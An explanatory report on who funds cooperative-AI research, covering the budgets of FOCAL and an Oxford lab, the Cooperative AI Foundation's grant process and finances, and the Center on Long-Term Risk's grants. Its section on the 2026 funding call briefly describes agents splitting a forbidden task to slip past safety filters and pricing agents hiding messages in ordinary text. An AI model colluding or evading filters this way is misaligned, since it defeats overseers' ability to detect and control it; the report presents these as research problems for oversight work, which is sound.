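This estimate assumes that a doctoral student receives a stipend of $40,000 a year, the most that CAIF's own doctoral fellowship pays for living costs, according to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. It also assumes that the lab pays the student's full tuition of $50,000, so each student costs $90,000 a year before overhead. For a postdoc, it assumes a salary of $75,000 plus 25% for benefits such as health insurance, for a total of $93,750 a year. Carnegie Mellon University has charged benefit rates between 24.4% and 25.8% for full-time staff since the 2022 fiscal year.

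The overhead Carnegie Mellon charges depends on the type of funding. Its on-campus rate for research grants from private funders has been 63% throughout the life of the lab. The rate for federal grants that began in the 2022 fiscal year (July 2021 to June 2022) was 50.3%, and that rate applies for the life of the award. For gifts, the university charges only an administrative fee, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Rates and Fees* gives as 12% in the 2020 fiscal year, the latest one listed. The calculation assumes that the fee had not changed by 2021 and that the university takes it out of the gift at the start.

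Federal rules exempt tuition from overhead, and the calculation assumes that Carnegie Mellon does the same with private grants. At an overhead rate *r*, a student costs $40,000 × (1 + *r*) + $50,000 a year, and a postdoc costs $93,750 × (1 + *r*). At 63%, a student costs $115,200 and a postdoc about $152,800. Dividing $3.5 million by these costs gives the first two columns of figures in the table. The last column shows how long the money would fund a group of one postdoc and four students.

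| Overhead | Student-years, if all students | Postdoc-years, if all postdocs | Years for one postdoc and four students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 37.3 | 7.7 |
| 12% fee on a gift | 34.2 | 32.9 | 6.8 |
| 50.3%, as on a federal grant | 31.8 | 24.8 | 6.0 |
| 63%, as on a private research grant | 30.4 | 22.9 | 5.7 |

Carnegie Mellon called both payments gifts in 2022, so the second row is the most likely. For the group in the last column, gift status leaves about $490,000 more for people than a private research grant at the full rate, which is nearly as much as CAIF's whole contribution. CAIF's share may not have been a gift, because the foundation calls it a grant and gives it an end date, and the university's profile of Conitzer lists both payments under research grants. If only the $3 million came as a gift, the group would last about 6.6 years.

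Overhead also affects the choice between hiring a postdoc and a student. A postdoc costs about 4% more than a student when there is no overhead and about a third more at the full private rate, because overhead applies to salaries but not to tuition. A professor with gift money can choose whichever suits the work better.

The least certain assumption is that the gifts pay tuition. If the department covered it, the gifts would pay for 77 student-years after the fee, more than twice the figure in the table. But the estimate is just as likely to be too high, since it leaves out pay rises, travel, computing, visitors and any summer salary for Conitzer. Adding $100,000 a year for all of these would cut the 6.8 years to about 5.6. If spending began in autumn 2022, the founding money would then last until early 2028.

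Carnegie Mellon's rules also qualify the earlier estimate that a foundation with a low overhead ceiling gets around 40% more research for its dollar. When a private research grant pays less than the federal overhead rate, the professor's school must cover part of the shortfall from its own budget. The school therefore pays for some of the funder's saving, which gives a dean reason to prefer a gift to a grant.

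### One postdoc at Oxford

In the same announcement, CAIF promised a much smaller sum, $200,000, to help Jakob Foerster, an associate professor at Oxford, set up a lab on multi-agent learning, which became the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR). The money paid for the lab's first postdoc, Christian Schroeder de Witt, who worked on multi-agent reinforcement learning and climate policy models. The lab studies agents that take account of how other agents learn and may try to influence that learning. For example, when two trading programs adjust to each other's prices every day, each one's behaviour today affects what the other will do next week.

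CAIF now lists the grant as £166,370, running from 2021 to 2023. The two sums match at an exchange rate of $1.20 to the pound, below the rate at the time of the announcement, so CAIF and Oxford may have fixed the amount in pounds some months later. If the money covered one person for two full years and nobody else contributed, a postdoc-year at Oxford cost about £83,000, or $100,000. At that price, $3.5 million would buy 35 postdoc-years, close to the estimate for a gift to Carnegie Mellon. But the dates could also cover three years of work, which would lower the cost to about £55,000 a year.

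CAIF's claim that the grant helped Foerster's lab to "scale faster" is modest and believable. Foerster already had his post and his plans, and doctoral students could join him through Oxford's engineering department or one of its doctoral training programmes. The foundation's money bought an earlier start with a particular person. Carnegie Mellon's lab owes more to its donors, since they paid for its founding and its name came with their money. But Conitzer had been a full professor for a decade and would have run a research group without them, though the money may have affected his choice of problems. He could have paid for some of the lab's people with other grants, so the 30-odd person-years in the table are an upper limit on what the gifts added.

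### Who pays for the lab now

Nobody has published a full account of FOCAL's current funding, so the best evidence is in the acknowledgments of the lab's papers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which Conitzer and several co-authors released in August 2026, studies whether signs of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. In it, Conitzer and two of his students, Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker, thank CAIF, Macroscopic Ventures and Jaan Tallinn's donor-advised fund at Founders Pledge for financial support. They give no amounts or dates and mention no federal agency. Other work in the lab could still have federal funding, but both founding donors were evidently still supporting the lab's work five years on.

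It is unclear whether they have given more since 2021. On the estimate above, Macroscopic Ventures' original $3 million could still be paying salaries. The organization could easily afford a renewal, since it gave away around $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum. CAIF's listed grant ended in 2025, so either the old money paid for early work on the paper or the foundation has renewed its support. CAIF last updated its grant list in December 2024 and warned that recent approvals might be missing, so the list doesn't show which is true.

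Tallinn's share is the least visible. Donors pay into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity, and the charity makes grants on their advice, usually without publishing which donor was behind each one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does publish the grants it recommends to Tallinn. Its list from 2021 to 2026 includes $255,000 for another Carnegie Mellon group, the Laboratory for Social Minds, but nothing for FOCAL. His support for FOCAL therefore seems to have gone by a separate route, and its size is not public.

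Students bring in some money too. Conitzer's co-author Caspar Oesterheld had a scholarship from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Tewolde and Berker hold CAIF's doctoral fellowships, and two other contributors to the 2026 paper had places on its summer programme. A doctoral fellowship at the full $40,000 covers less than half of the $90,000 a year assumed above for each student. Unless the university or another funder pays the tuition, Conitzer still has to find about $50,000 a year for each fellow.

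## How the Cooperative AI Foundation chooses its grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) chose its first two university labs, at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, before researchers could apply for grants. In 2024 it launched a grant programme with four deadlines and received just over 350 proposals. It funded three and spent less than half of that year's grant budget. CAIF blamed itself for this and changed the rules for 2025. In 2026 it joined several larger funders in a funding call worth up to $10 million.

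### The path of an application

In 2024, a professor who wanted a Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) grant to study how AI agents bargain had to write a full proposal from the start. The median grant was about £150,000. Applicants had little guidance because CAIF had made its scope as wide as it could within cooperative AI. CAIF's technical staff read the proposals first, hiring reviewers to help when there were too many proposals to handle alone, and sent promising ones to outside experts. A grantmaking committee that relied on senior outside researchers then recommended funding or rejection, according to CAIF's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*.

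Under the rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, the managing director and research director make the final decision on grants below £50,000, and the trustees decide on larger ones. The trustees are unpaid, and their chair during the 2024 rounds was Allan Dafoe, first author of cooperative AI's founding paper. The professor's request would have gone to the trustees, as would eleven of the twelve grants that CAIF had listed by December 2024, if the same rule had applied throughout. The exception is a £10,000 grant for a researcher at University College London.

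CAIF left the recommendation to outsiders, partly for their expertise and partly to keep a few people from holding all the power, whereas outside reviewers at NSF only advise. From the third deadline, CAIF also let the committee overrule the staff on which proposals should go to outside experts.

This worked poorly. The advisers had other jobs and were sometimes unavailable, so the committee's membership changed between rounds. That made it hard to learn from earlier decisions or to hold anyone to account for them. Each of the two committee stages also added about a week.

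### Three grants from 350 proposals

The three grants totalled £657,000. CAIF had also asked two applicants to revise their proposals, and funding both would have added about £170,000. Three awards from 350 applications is a success rate of 0.9%, which would rise to 1.4% with the two revised proposals. NSF's rate in fiscal year 2025 was 19%.

The comparison favors NSF because CAIF found that a large majority of its applications were unrelated to its subject. If 80% were out of scope, five awards from the remaining 70 would still be a success rate of only 7%. CAIF's rate would match NSF's only if 26 of its applications had been relevant.

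CAIF does not name the three winners in its account of the year, but the audited accounts give a good idea of who they were. They list 2024 payments of £276,001 to the University of Michigan, £233,416 to the University of Washington and £169,401 to Harvard. These total £678,818, close enough to £657,000 that exchange rate changes could explain the difference. If these were the three grants, one went to Michael Wellman's game theory group at Michigan.

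CAIF had money for more grants. If the £657,000 it awarded was less than half of its budget, it had planned to give away more than £1.3 million. It accepted no proposal as first submitted. One of the three winners had already revised its proposal, and the other two had to meet conditions based on the reviews. CAIF attributed this to its own poor communication about what cooperative AI is and which work it most wanted.

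A second reason is probably that CAIF looks for neglected subjects, and few people can write a strong proposal on a subject that few people study. NSF rarely has this problem in auctions or voting theory, where hundreds of researchers know what a good project looks like.

If each proposal took a week to write, applicants spent about seven working years on them. A postdoc at Oxford may have cost CAIF roughly £83,000 a year, and at that rate £657,000 pays for about eight years of research. Staff and volunteers also spent a lot of time on proposals that had little chance, because CAIF's policy was to send doubtful ones on to the next stage.

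CAIF wrote detailed comments for many of the applicants it rejected. Some of them took any comment as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that CAIF would never have funded. Several others did not resubmit, even though CAIF liked their ideas and had encouraged them to try again.

CAIF has accepted applicants for its PhD fellowships at several times the rate for its research grants. The first fellowship competition, in autumn 2024, drew 150 applications, of which CAIF judged 30% relevant and of high quality. It offered places to 16 students (11%), eight with full funding and eight with other benefits only. For 2026 it chose 14 fellows from 240 applications (about 6%), according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

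### What changed in 2025

The Cooperative AI Foundation's main change was to split the application into two stages. Under its *Research Grants 2025*, a professor would first send a proposal of at most two pages with a total budget, and only a small number of applicants would go on to write a full proposal. Those applicants would get reviewers' comments in time to respond and revise, while the rest would get no feedback. NSF, by contrast, sends every applicant the full reviews.

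CAIF also replaced its open invitation with a list of research areas and required applicants to choose at least one. The two priority areas were understanding and evaluating the capabilities that matter for cooperation, and doing the same for propensities. A capability is something an agent can do, such as make a credible promise, while a propensity is something it tends to do, such as keep a promise even when it would benefit from breaking it.

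The guidelines ruled out much related work. CAIF thinks the worst failures of cooperation happen between agents with different objectives, so it gives less weight to settings where agents share the same objective. It generally will not fund work on aligning one AI system with one person. Stuart Russell's game, in which a person and a robot share a payoff, falls into both categories. CAIF also considered coordination between self-driving cars too narrow, although Dafoe and his co-authors had used self-driving cars to explain the subject.

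CAIF warned that it was less likely to value theoretical analysis whose assumptions are so restrictive that it reveals nothing about real advanced AI systems. This does not exclude game theory, but theorists would need to justify their assumptions. For example, a theorist who proves a result about two players who know each other's payoffs exactly would need to explain why it still matters when players lack that knowledge.

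Staff took over recommending grants in 2025. Outside advisers could still comment on the shortlist and final choices and make their own recommendations, but CAIF wanted decisions to lie with staff who were closely involved in the process and accountable for those decisions. This is closer to NSF's arrangement than the 2024 process was, though NSF programme officers do not have a mission like CAIF's to apply. Advisers may apply for grants, in which case CAIF relies more on external reviewers. This matters in a small field where Vincent Conitzer, for example, is both an adviser and a recipient.

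CAIF also decided to reject more proposals early, even though it had struggled to spend its money. It expected this to cut the effort on the early stages by about 40% while losing very few good proposals, and planned to use the saved time to help the best applicants fix flaws in their proposals. CAIF assumed that exceptional proposals are easy to recognise, but this may be less true of theory proposals, where two pages leave little room to show why a theorem would matter.

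The new early-career track offered individuals up to £100,000 for projects of up to a year. CAIF considered the benefit to the applicant's career as well as the value of the project. The first award went to Sophia Hatz, an associate professor of peace research at Uppsala University, which suggests that CAIF interpreted "early-career" broadly.

CAIF's ordinary terms still limited projects to two years and overhead to 10% of direct costs. The foundation would not pay staff for teaching, which probably rules out a teaching buy-out. Universities received the money as grants, not unconditional gifts.

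CAIF seems to have got the volume of grants it wanted. It made three in 2024 and, going by the dates on its list, at least seven in 2025 by 22 July, including four it had not yet described.

### One donor, two commitments

Almost all of CAIF's money comes from Macroscopic Ventures. In 2024 CAIF's income was £2,368,177, of which all but £8,165 came from grants. According to the trustees' report, Macroscopic provided $3.0 million that year, which is about £2.36 million at $1.27 to the pound, or roughly all of CAIF's grant income.

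Macroscopic's founding commitment to CAIF in 2021 was $15 million, and a 2026 job advertisement, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer*, still uses that figure. In the 2024 accounts, however, the $3.0 million is one payment within a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. CAIF has not explained how the two commitments fit together. The simplest reading is that Macroscopic had already paid $3.6 million of the $15 million when the four years began, leaving $11.4 million.

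The accounts allow a rough check. This table uses approximate exchange rates of $1.20, $1.24 and $1.27 to the pound.

| Period | CAIF's income from grants | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | At least £2.46 million, the amount left at the end of 2022 | At least $3.0 million |
| 2023 | £1.95 million | $2.4 million |
| 2024 | £2.36 million | $3.0 million |

The figures are consistent if the four years ran from 2023 to 2026. The first $3.6 million would have covered the $3.0 million left at the end of 2022 and about $0.6 million of earlier spending. Payments of $2.4 million in 2023 and $3.0 million in each of the next three years then add up to exactly $11.4 million. If the four years began in 2024 instead, CAIF had already received at least $5.4 million, and Macroscopic's total would be at least $16.8 million. The 2023 start is more likely, since CAIF would probably not keep advertising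 $15 million if it had been promised more, but this is an inference from a few rounded numbers.

It also suggests that the founding money runs out in 2026. That would explain why CAIF advertised for a first chief executive who would build a "diversified funding base". Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that the trustees had appointed Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, to start in October 2026.

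At the end of 2024, CAIF held £2.72 million in reserves, about eighteen times the £150,000 its own policy requires, largely because it had found few proposals to fund. Grants made up 59% of its £1.73 million spending that year, down from 77% in 2023. The rest went mainly on staff (£381,545) and events (£249,931).

### Who received the grants

CAIF doesn't sort its grants by academic field, so the classification in this table is an editorial judgment based on the lead researchers' main field, and some cases are debatable. The first twelve rows are the grants CAIF had listed by December 2024, with economics and computation at the top. The last five come from a list the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) published in July 2025. The table omits the four grants CAIF had not yet described by then and any awarded since.

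| Lead researchers and institution | Field | Dates | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | Economics and computation | 2021–2025 | $500,000 | Founding of FOCAL |
| Joseph Halpern, Cornell | Economics and computation | 2023–2025 | $123,682 | Defining and signalling intentions |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | Economics and computation | 2024 | $140,000 | Leaders whose commitments make others cooperate |
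| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | Economics and computation | 2024–2025 | $233,264 | Aligning an AI system with a group |
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | Economics and computation | 2024–2026 | $347,424 | Measuring how cooperative AI agents are |
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | Machine learning | 2021–2023 | £166,370 | Learning among several agents |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | Machine learning | 2023–2024 | $134,175 | A contest in cooperative AI |
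| Akbir Khan, University College London | Machine learning | 2023 | £10,000 | Influencing how an opponent learns |
| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | Complex systems | 2023–2025 | €172,000 | Cooperation that nobody designed |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Psychology and robotics | 2024–2025 | $500,000 | How people judge helping and hindering |
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | Machine learning | 2023–2025 | $450,000 | Negotiation and deception by language models |
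| Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | Cognitive science | 2024–2026 | $293,574 | Norms among self-interested agents |
| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | Machine learning | 2024–2025 | $150,974 | Adapting quickly to new partners |
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | Machine learning | 2025–2026 | £74,344 | How models acquire goals such as spite |
| Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | Peace research | 2025–2026 | 639,830 Swedish kronor | Measuring the ability to coerce |
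| Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | Machine learning | 2024–2027 | $213,707 | Help for humanitarian negotiators |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | Peace research | 2025 | 373,000 Swedish kronor | AI agents and international security |

The five grants to researchers in economics and computation total $1,344,370. The other seven in the December 2024 list total $1,377,749 plus £176,370 and €172,000, or about $1.78 million. Game theorists therefore received about 43% of the money in that list. The share falls to about 32% without FOCAL's founding grant, which CAIF awarded before it took applications. With FOCAL's grant and the five later grants included, the share is 36%. None of the later grants went to the field, but five grants are too few to show a trend, and three of the field's grants had started only in 2024.

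The share also overstates how much theory CAIF paid for. Gerstgrasser and Parkes study a leader who commits to a strategy before others choose theirs, as a city does when it sets a road toll before drivers plan their routes. Their project trains learning agents to find such strategies, which game theorists have long studied. Wellman and Chakraborty want to score agents, including language models, by the results they bring about and not just by how much weight they give to others' interests.

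Procaccia's project, the closest to classical social choice, is about how an AI system should act for a whole group whose preferences it has learned by watching its members. Adding up people's benefits is unreliable because nobody knows whether one person's 10 means the same as another's. Suppose policy A is worth 4 to each of two people, and policy B is worth 9 to one and 1 to the other. B has the larger sum, 10 to 8. But if the second person's benefits are measured on a scale ten times finer, A has the larger sum, 44 to 19, even though the benefits themselves haven't changed.

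Procaccia's alternative, Nash welfare, multiplies the benefits. A then beats B by 16 to 9 on the original scale and by 160 to 90 on the new one. He also studies voting, which needs only each person's ranking of the options, so changing the scale doesn't affect the result there either.

Conitzer, Procaccia and Wellman had all held NSF awards, so CAIF was mostly backing theorists whom other reviewers had already approved. It took more risk in its choice of subjects, funding Procaccia's and Wellman's work on AI systems, whereas NSF had supported Procaccia's work on voting and Wellman's on markets.

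### The 2026 call

On 11 June 2026, CAIF and its partners opened a competition for up to $10 million, roughly two and a half times the combined value of the seventeen grants in the table. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* names the partners. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government funder of ambitious research. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the call. CAIF has not published how much each partner is contributing.

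Google DeepMind, where CAIF trustee Thore Graepel works, argues that most safety tests examine one model at a time, although millions of agents from different companies will soon negotiate and trade with each other. The company's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) adds that no single lab can solve the problem and that independent researchers are needed to make safety standards credible.

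The call has four areas:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds** are realistic simulations, such as a virtual marketplace, in which researchers can watch many agents interact without risk to anyone. The funders stress this area because they think progress in the others depends on it.
- **The science of agent networks** covers behaviour that appears only in groups. For example, several agents might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, so that no agent's safety filter notices it.
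- **Agent infrastructure** means the systems for identity, reputation and commitment that agents will rely on. Ratings work for human sellers, but someone who can copy an agent a thousand times can have the copies rate each other.
- **Oversight and control** includes detecting secret cooperation, such as pricing agents that hide messages to each other in ordinary text, and tracing a failure back to the agent that caused it.

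Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious work, over one or two years. The whole fund would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or about 33 at $300,000. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders judge scientific quality, feasibility, the team and the cost, much as NSF reviewers would. They also ask whether commercial interests would leave the problem unsolved, which is a version of CAIF's neglectedness test.

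Schmidt Sciences runs the competition, and its terms differ from CAIF's usual ones. It generally pays in one-year gifts or grants and decides whether to fund each further year based on the project's progress. A professor who hires a student for a two-year project would therefore be sure of only the first year's money, although Schmidt Sciences will pay more in advance where a university's hiring rules require it.

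Applications closed in early August, and CAIF expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026. It had not done so by early October.

### How much room there is for theory

The full research agenda in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* excludes "toy systems", including simple auctions and classical games such as repeated games with a fixed table of payoffs, unless the applicant has a credible way to extend the results to large numbers of language-model agents with tools and lasting memory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* contains the same rule. The rule would exclude the game between the two charitable funds and Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of two agents that undercut each other's quality, though both help to explain why the call exists.

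The agenda still includes several topics for theorists. One is a formal definition of when a group of agents counts as an agent itself. Others are mechanism design that promotes cooperation among the strongest current models, and what information to reveal to which agents. A further topic is agents that make binding commitments by handing a decision to a sub-agent whose code others can check. This research is close to open-source game theory, one of FOCAL's main subjects, and the agenda cites Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper in this area.

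The foundation's grantmaking has changed enough that only one of its five earlier grants to game theorists would clearly fit the current call. Wellman and Chakraborty's project would fit easily, since it already covers language models. Gerstgrasser and Parkes would probably have to replace their learning agents with stronger ones. Halpern would need to show how his definition of intention could be put into a working system, because the call excludes purely conceptual work. Procaccia's project would probably be out of scope, since it is about aligning one system with several people. FOCAL's research on code-reading players would clearly fit, but the call does not cover open-ended founding grants like the one the lab received.

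The 2026 rules apply only to the joint call. They also exclude AI that helps people negotiate, which CAIF had funded at Harvard a year or so earlier and still considers part of its mission. The funders say some of the excluded topics are already being pursued through other channels. Theorists can also look to the UK's AI Security Institute, whose *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists the subject as a research area in its own right. The institute hopes this research will produce new abstractions.

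A theorist who applies to the joint call will probably need different staff. Someone has to build the simulation and run hundreds of agents, which a student who came to prove theorems may not want to do. The group also has to pay for the computing. A theory group could instead partner with a machine learning lab, which the funders encourage. The proof would then be one part of a larger empirical project.

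### What CAIF can measure

CAIF published its first impact report in March 2025, covering its work up to the end of 2024. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025), its associate director for research and grants, says the report mainly describes CAIF's activities and why they are expected to help. Many of the projects had not finished, and she thinks it is too early to judge their long-term effects. The trustees agree in the 2024 accounts, explaining that most of the effects they want will take years.

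CAIF can count participation in its events. Of the respondents from its 2024 summer school, 74% said it had made them more interested in a career in cooperative AI. The school had 46 attendees, so that is at most 34 people, who had recently chosen to attend and were answering their host's survey. Most respondents at a retreat for 38 senior researchers said it had led to new projects or collaborations, which CAIF could later check by looking for the resulting papers.

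In a contest in autumn 2024, CAIF asked participants to build language-model agents that cooperate in text-based scenarios similar to tabletop role-playing games. It received 878 submissions from 197 participants, and 15 did better than the best agent the organisers had supplied for comparison. The result shows that CAIF can attract people to a problem, and perhaps that the problem is hard.

CAIF's clearest claim of influence is on policy. It helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and reports that later drafts included most of the multi-agent risks it had proposed. Outsiders can check this by comparing the drafts, although other participants may have asked for the same changes.

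Most of the money went to research grants, which are harder to assess. CAIF selects projects partly because it expects they would not happen without its support, but Tilli does not estimate how often that was true. CAIF could easily learn something about this by asking the applicants it rejected in 2024, at least those with relevant proposals, whether they found other funding and did the work anyway.

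## The Center on Long-Term Risk's grants to students and a professor

The CLR Fund has made 46 grants totaling about $1.6 million since September 2018, less than half of what two donors gave to found Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon. The fund's managers published their reasons for every grant up to the end of 2021, which few funders do, and these explanations are still on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website. They described applicants' weaknesses as well as their strengths, and several times admitted that they disagreed or that the research might lead nowhere.

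### Three managers and a simple majority

The fund pools money from private donors. Three managers choose the grants by simple majority and accept applications at any time. Since 2023 the managers have been Tobias Baumann, who is doing a doctorate on cooperation in machine learning; Emery Cooper, a former researcher at the Center who now works in Conitzer's lab; and Stefan Torges, the Center's former director of operations. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, one reason to pool donations is that some academic grants have a minimum useful size. For example, fifty donors with $5,000 each can together pay for a doctoral student, which none of them could do alone.

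In 2019 four applicants asked for $75,000 to simulate a race between developers of powerful technologies and find out when the developers might cooperate. The managers consulted advisers inside and outside the Center. Many liked the general direction, but one who read the proposal closely was tentatively negative, and another doubted that such simulations could yet be useful for understanding AI races. The managers gave $20,000, mainly as an investment in the applicants' careers, and encouraged them to consider other research. On a public page that names all four applicants, the managers also wrote that the team had not engaged with criticism as productively as other grantees, whereas NSF sends such comments only to the applicant.

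The managers could approve a grant on little evidence. In 2021 Nisan Stiennon received $81,000 to spend a year proving theorems about what it means for two programs to cooperate when each can read the other's code. The managers relied on his CV, one reference and one conversation with a member of the Center's staff. They thought his question was central to the Center's research agenda but were unsure about his methods. This process is quick and leaves room for unusual ideas, but it gives a few people's impressions far more weight than they would have on an NSF panel.

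### The Michigan grant

On 14 October 2021 the fund paid $251,060 to the University of Michigan for two years of research under Michael Wellman. This is its largest grant, about 15% of everything it has given away. Wellman was to extend empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method for studying games too complicated to write down, and use it to design and evaluate bargaining agents.

The method estimates payoffs by simulation instead of assuming them. A negotiation that lasts many rounds has too many possible strategies to list, so the analyst picks a few, simulates every pairing many times, and averages the results into a payoff table. Suppose two programs are dividing some goods, and each can use a firm strategy or a flexible one. Two firm programs often fail to agree and average 2 points each, while two flexible ones average 5 each. When a firm program meets a flexible one, the firm program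 averages 7 and the flexible one 3. The analyst then finds the table's equilibria. One firm program and one flexible program are in equilibrium, because switching strategies would lower the firm program's average from 7 to 5 and the flexible one's from 3 to 2. In another equilibrium, each program is firm two times in three, and both average only 3.7. A learning algorithm can then train a new strategy to do as well as possible against one of these equilibria. The analyst adds it to the table and repeats the process until training no longer finds a strategy that improves on the equilibrium payoff.

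*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes how researchers at Michigan have developed the method over about twenty years. They applied it early on to a tournament in which trading programs competed to run a supply chain. The programs bought far too many supplies, and in 2006 Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and colleagues simulated the game to see whether higher storage costs would stop them. Higher costs helped, but no reasonable level was enough. The method's main weakness is that an equilibrium of the table may not be an equilibrium of the full game, because a player could have a better strategy that nobody has tried. Theory gives few guarantees about this, so confidence in the results usually depends on further experiments.

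The grant paid for travel, computing, and people's time, including one graduate student's. The managers thought the group's publications might draw the attention of researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning to bargaining problems, which would complement the Center's own work. They also thought other researchers might use the group's tools, such as environments for training bargaining agents and ready-made algorithms for learning how to bargain.

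The managers argued that Wellman took the risks of advanced AI seriously, citing his affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, his past funding from the Future of Life Institute, and his talk at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. These ties show he was willing to work with people who share the fund's concerns. They are weaker evidence that he held those concerns himself, though the managers may also have known his views from conversation.

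The managers at the time, Brian Tomasik, Cooper and Torges, disagreed about "the ultimate merit of this line of research" but concluded that funding it was worth the risk. They did not publish their objections or the vote, which could have been two to one. One plausible objection is that a general method for analysing games might help designers of auctions and financial markets as much as it helps people worried about AI.

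### The papers that followed

Only one known paper acknowledges the grant. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2023) acknowledges NSF and the Effective Altruism Foundation, which paid out the CLR Fund's grants in 2021. The NSF award gave Mithun Chakraborty $175,000 over three years. Christine Konicki was then a doctoral student at Michigan, so she may be the graduate student the fund's grant supported.

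Their paper improves the payoff table. A table treats each strategy as a single unit and ignores the order of events within the game. Suppose a seller's opening price affects the chance that a second buyer appears. The usual method averages the results separately for each pair of strategies. Konicki and her colleagues instead represent part of the game as a tree, with branches for whether the second buyer appears. They can then pool all the simulated games that began with the same price to estimate the chance of each branch, so data on one pair of strategies also improves the estimates for others.

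They proved that this gives more accurate payoffs from the same number of simulations, and tested it on three games. Adding even one chance event to the model greatly reduced the error. But the games were abstract, with payoffs drawn at random, and none involved bargaining.

In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) later applied an improved version of the method to a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a set of items. Neither player knows how much the other values each item. Each also privately knows the payoff it will get if the talks fail, and can choose to reveal whether that payoff is high or low.

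The paper compared two ways of training new strategies in this game. The first trained them against ordinary Nash equilibria, which can depend on empty threats. Suppose a player whose fallback is worth 3 threatens to walk away from any offer below 8. If the other player believes this and offers 8, neither gains by changing its strategy, even though the first player would do better to accept an offer of 4 than to walk away. The second way trained them against subgame perfect equilibria, which rule out such threats by requiring each player's plan to make sense at every later stage of the game. This brought the method close to a solution faster. Since the Center worries about threats between AI systems, this result is closer to its interests than anything in the earlier paper.

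The 2025 paper appeared at a conference about a year and a half after the grant should have ended, so the fund's money may have paid for its early stages or for none of it. The authors published their code, the kind of tool the managers had hoped for, but the number of other researchers who have used it is unknown.

Wellman's group also used other funders' money to study bargaining. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) compared seventeen strategies and training methods on a negotiation game. Three of the four best performers simulated possible continuations of the game during play. The subject fits the CLR Fund's description of its grant almost exactly, but the paper lists the US Army Research Office and Open Philanthropy as funders. The Open Philanthropy money may have come through the Berkeley centre.

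Wellman also worked with Zun Li, Marc Lanctot and others on *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which tested bargaining agents against people playing for real money. In 547 games with 129 people, the agent selected for fairness averaged 5.98 points, while its human partners averaged 7.39. An agent trained only by playing against itself averaged 6.50, and its partners averaged 5.86. The paper came out while the CLR Fund's grant was running, but it is unclear whether the grant contributed.

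NSF's support for the original method lasted longer. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) acknowledges only Chakraborty's NSF award. Because the fund paid for part of a research programme that NSF also supported, it is hard to say how much of the work depended on the fund. The group later received a larger mission-driven grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation for its work on bargaining agents.

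### Paying for research time

Most of the fund's money has gone to individuals, usually to pay for their studies or to free them from other work. The table lists the main grants to people working on game theory or decision theory.

| Recipient | First payment | Amount | What the money paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, doctoral student in philosophy, North Carolina | 2018 | $27,450 | A year without teaching |
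| Arif Ahmed, reader in philosophy, Cambridge | 2019 | $81,503 | A year without teaching |
| Johannes Treutlein, master's student in computer science, Toronto | 2020 | $144,579 | Tuition and living costs |
| Anthony DiGiovanni, doctoral student in statistics, Michigan | 2020 | $83,343 | Tuition and a stipend in place of a teaching job |
| Caspar Oesterheld, doctoral student in computer science, Duke | 2021 | $100,000 | More research time, and travel to collaborators |
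| Nathaniel Sauerberg | 2023 | $15,277 | Relief from teaching |

Without the grant, DiGiovanni would have worked as a teaching assistant for an introductory class for about 15 hours a week over 15 weeks. The first payment, $36,081, covered one semester's tuition and a stipend of $2,700 a month for four months. That is about $160 for each of the 225 hours he could spend on research instead.

That payment covered a $10,800 stipend and $25,281 in tuition, which American universities usually waive for doctoral students who teach. The fund's second payment was the same size, but the third was $11,181, so someone else presumably paid the tuition that semester. DiGiovanni planned to spend the time on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which he could combine with his doctorate, and on research into how to prioritise work on s-risks.

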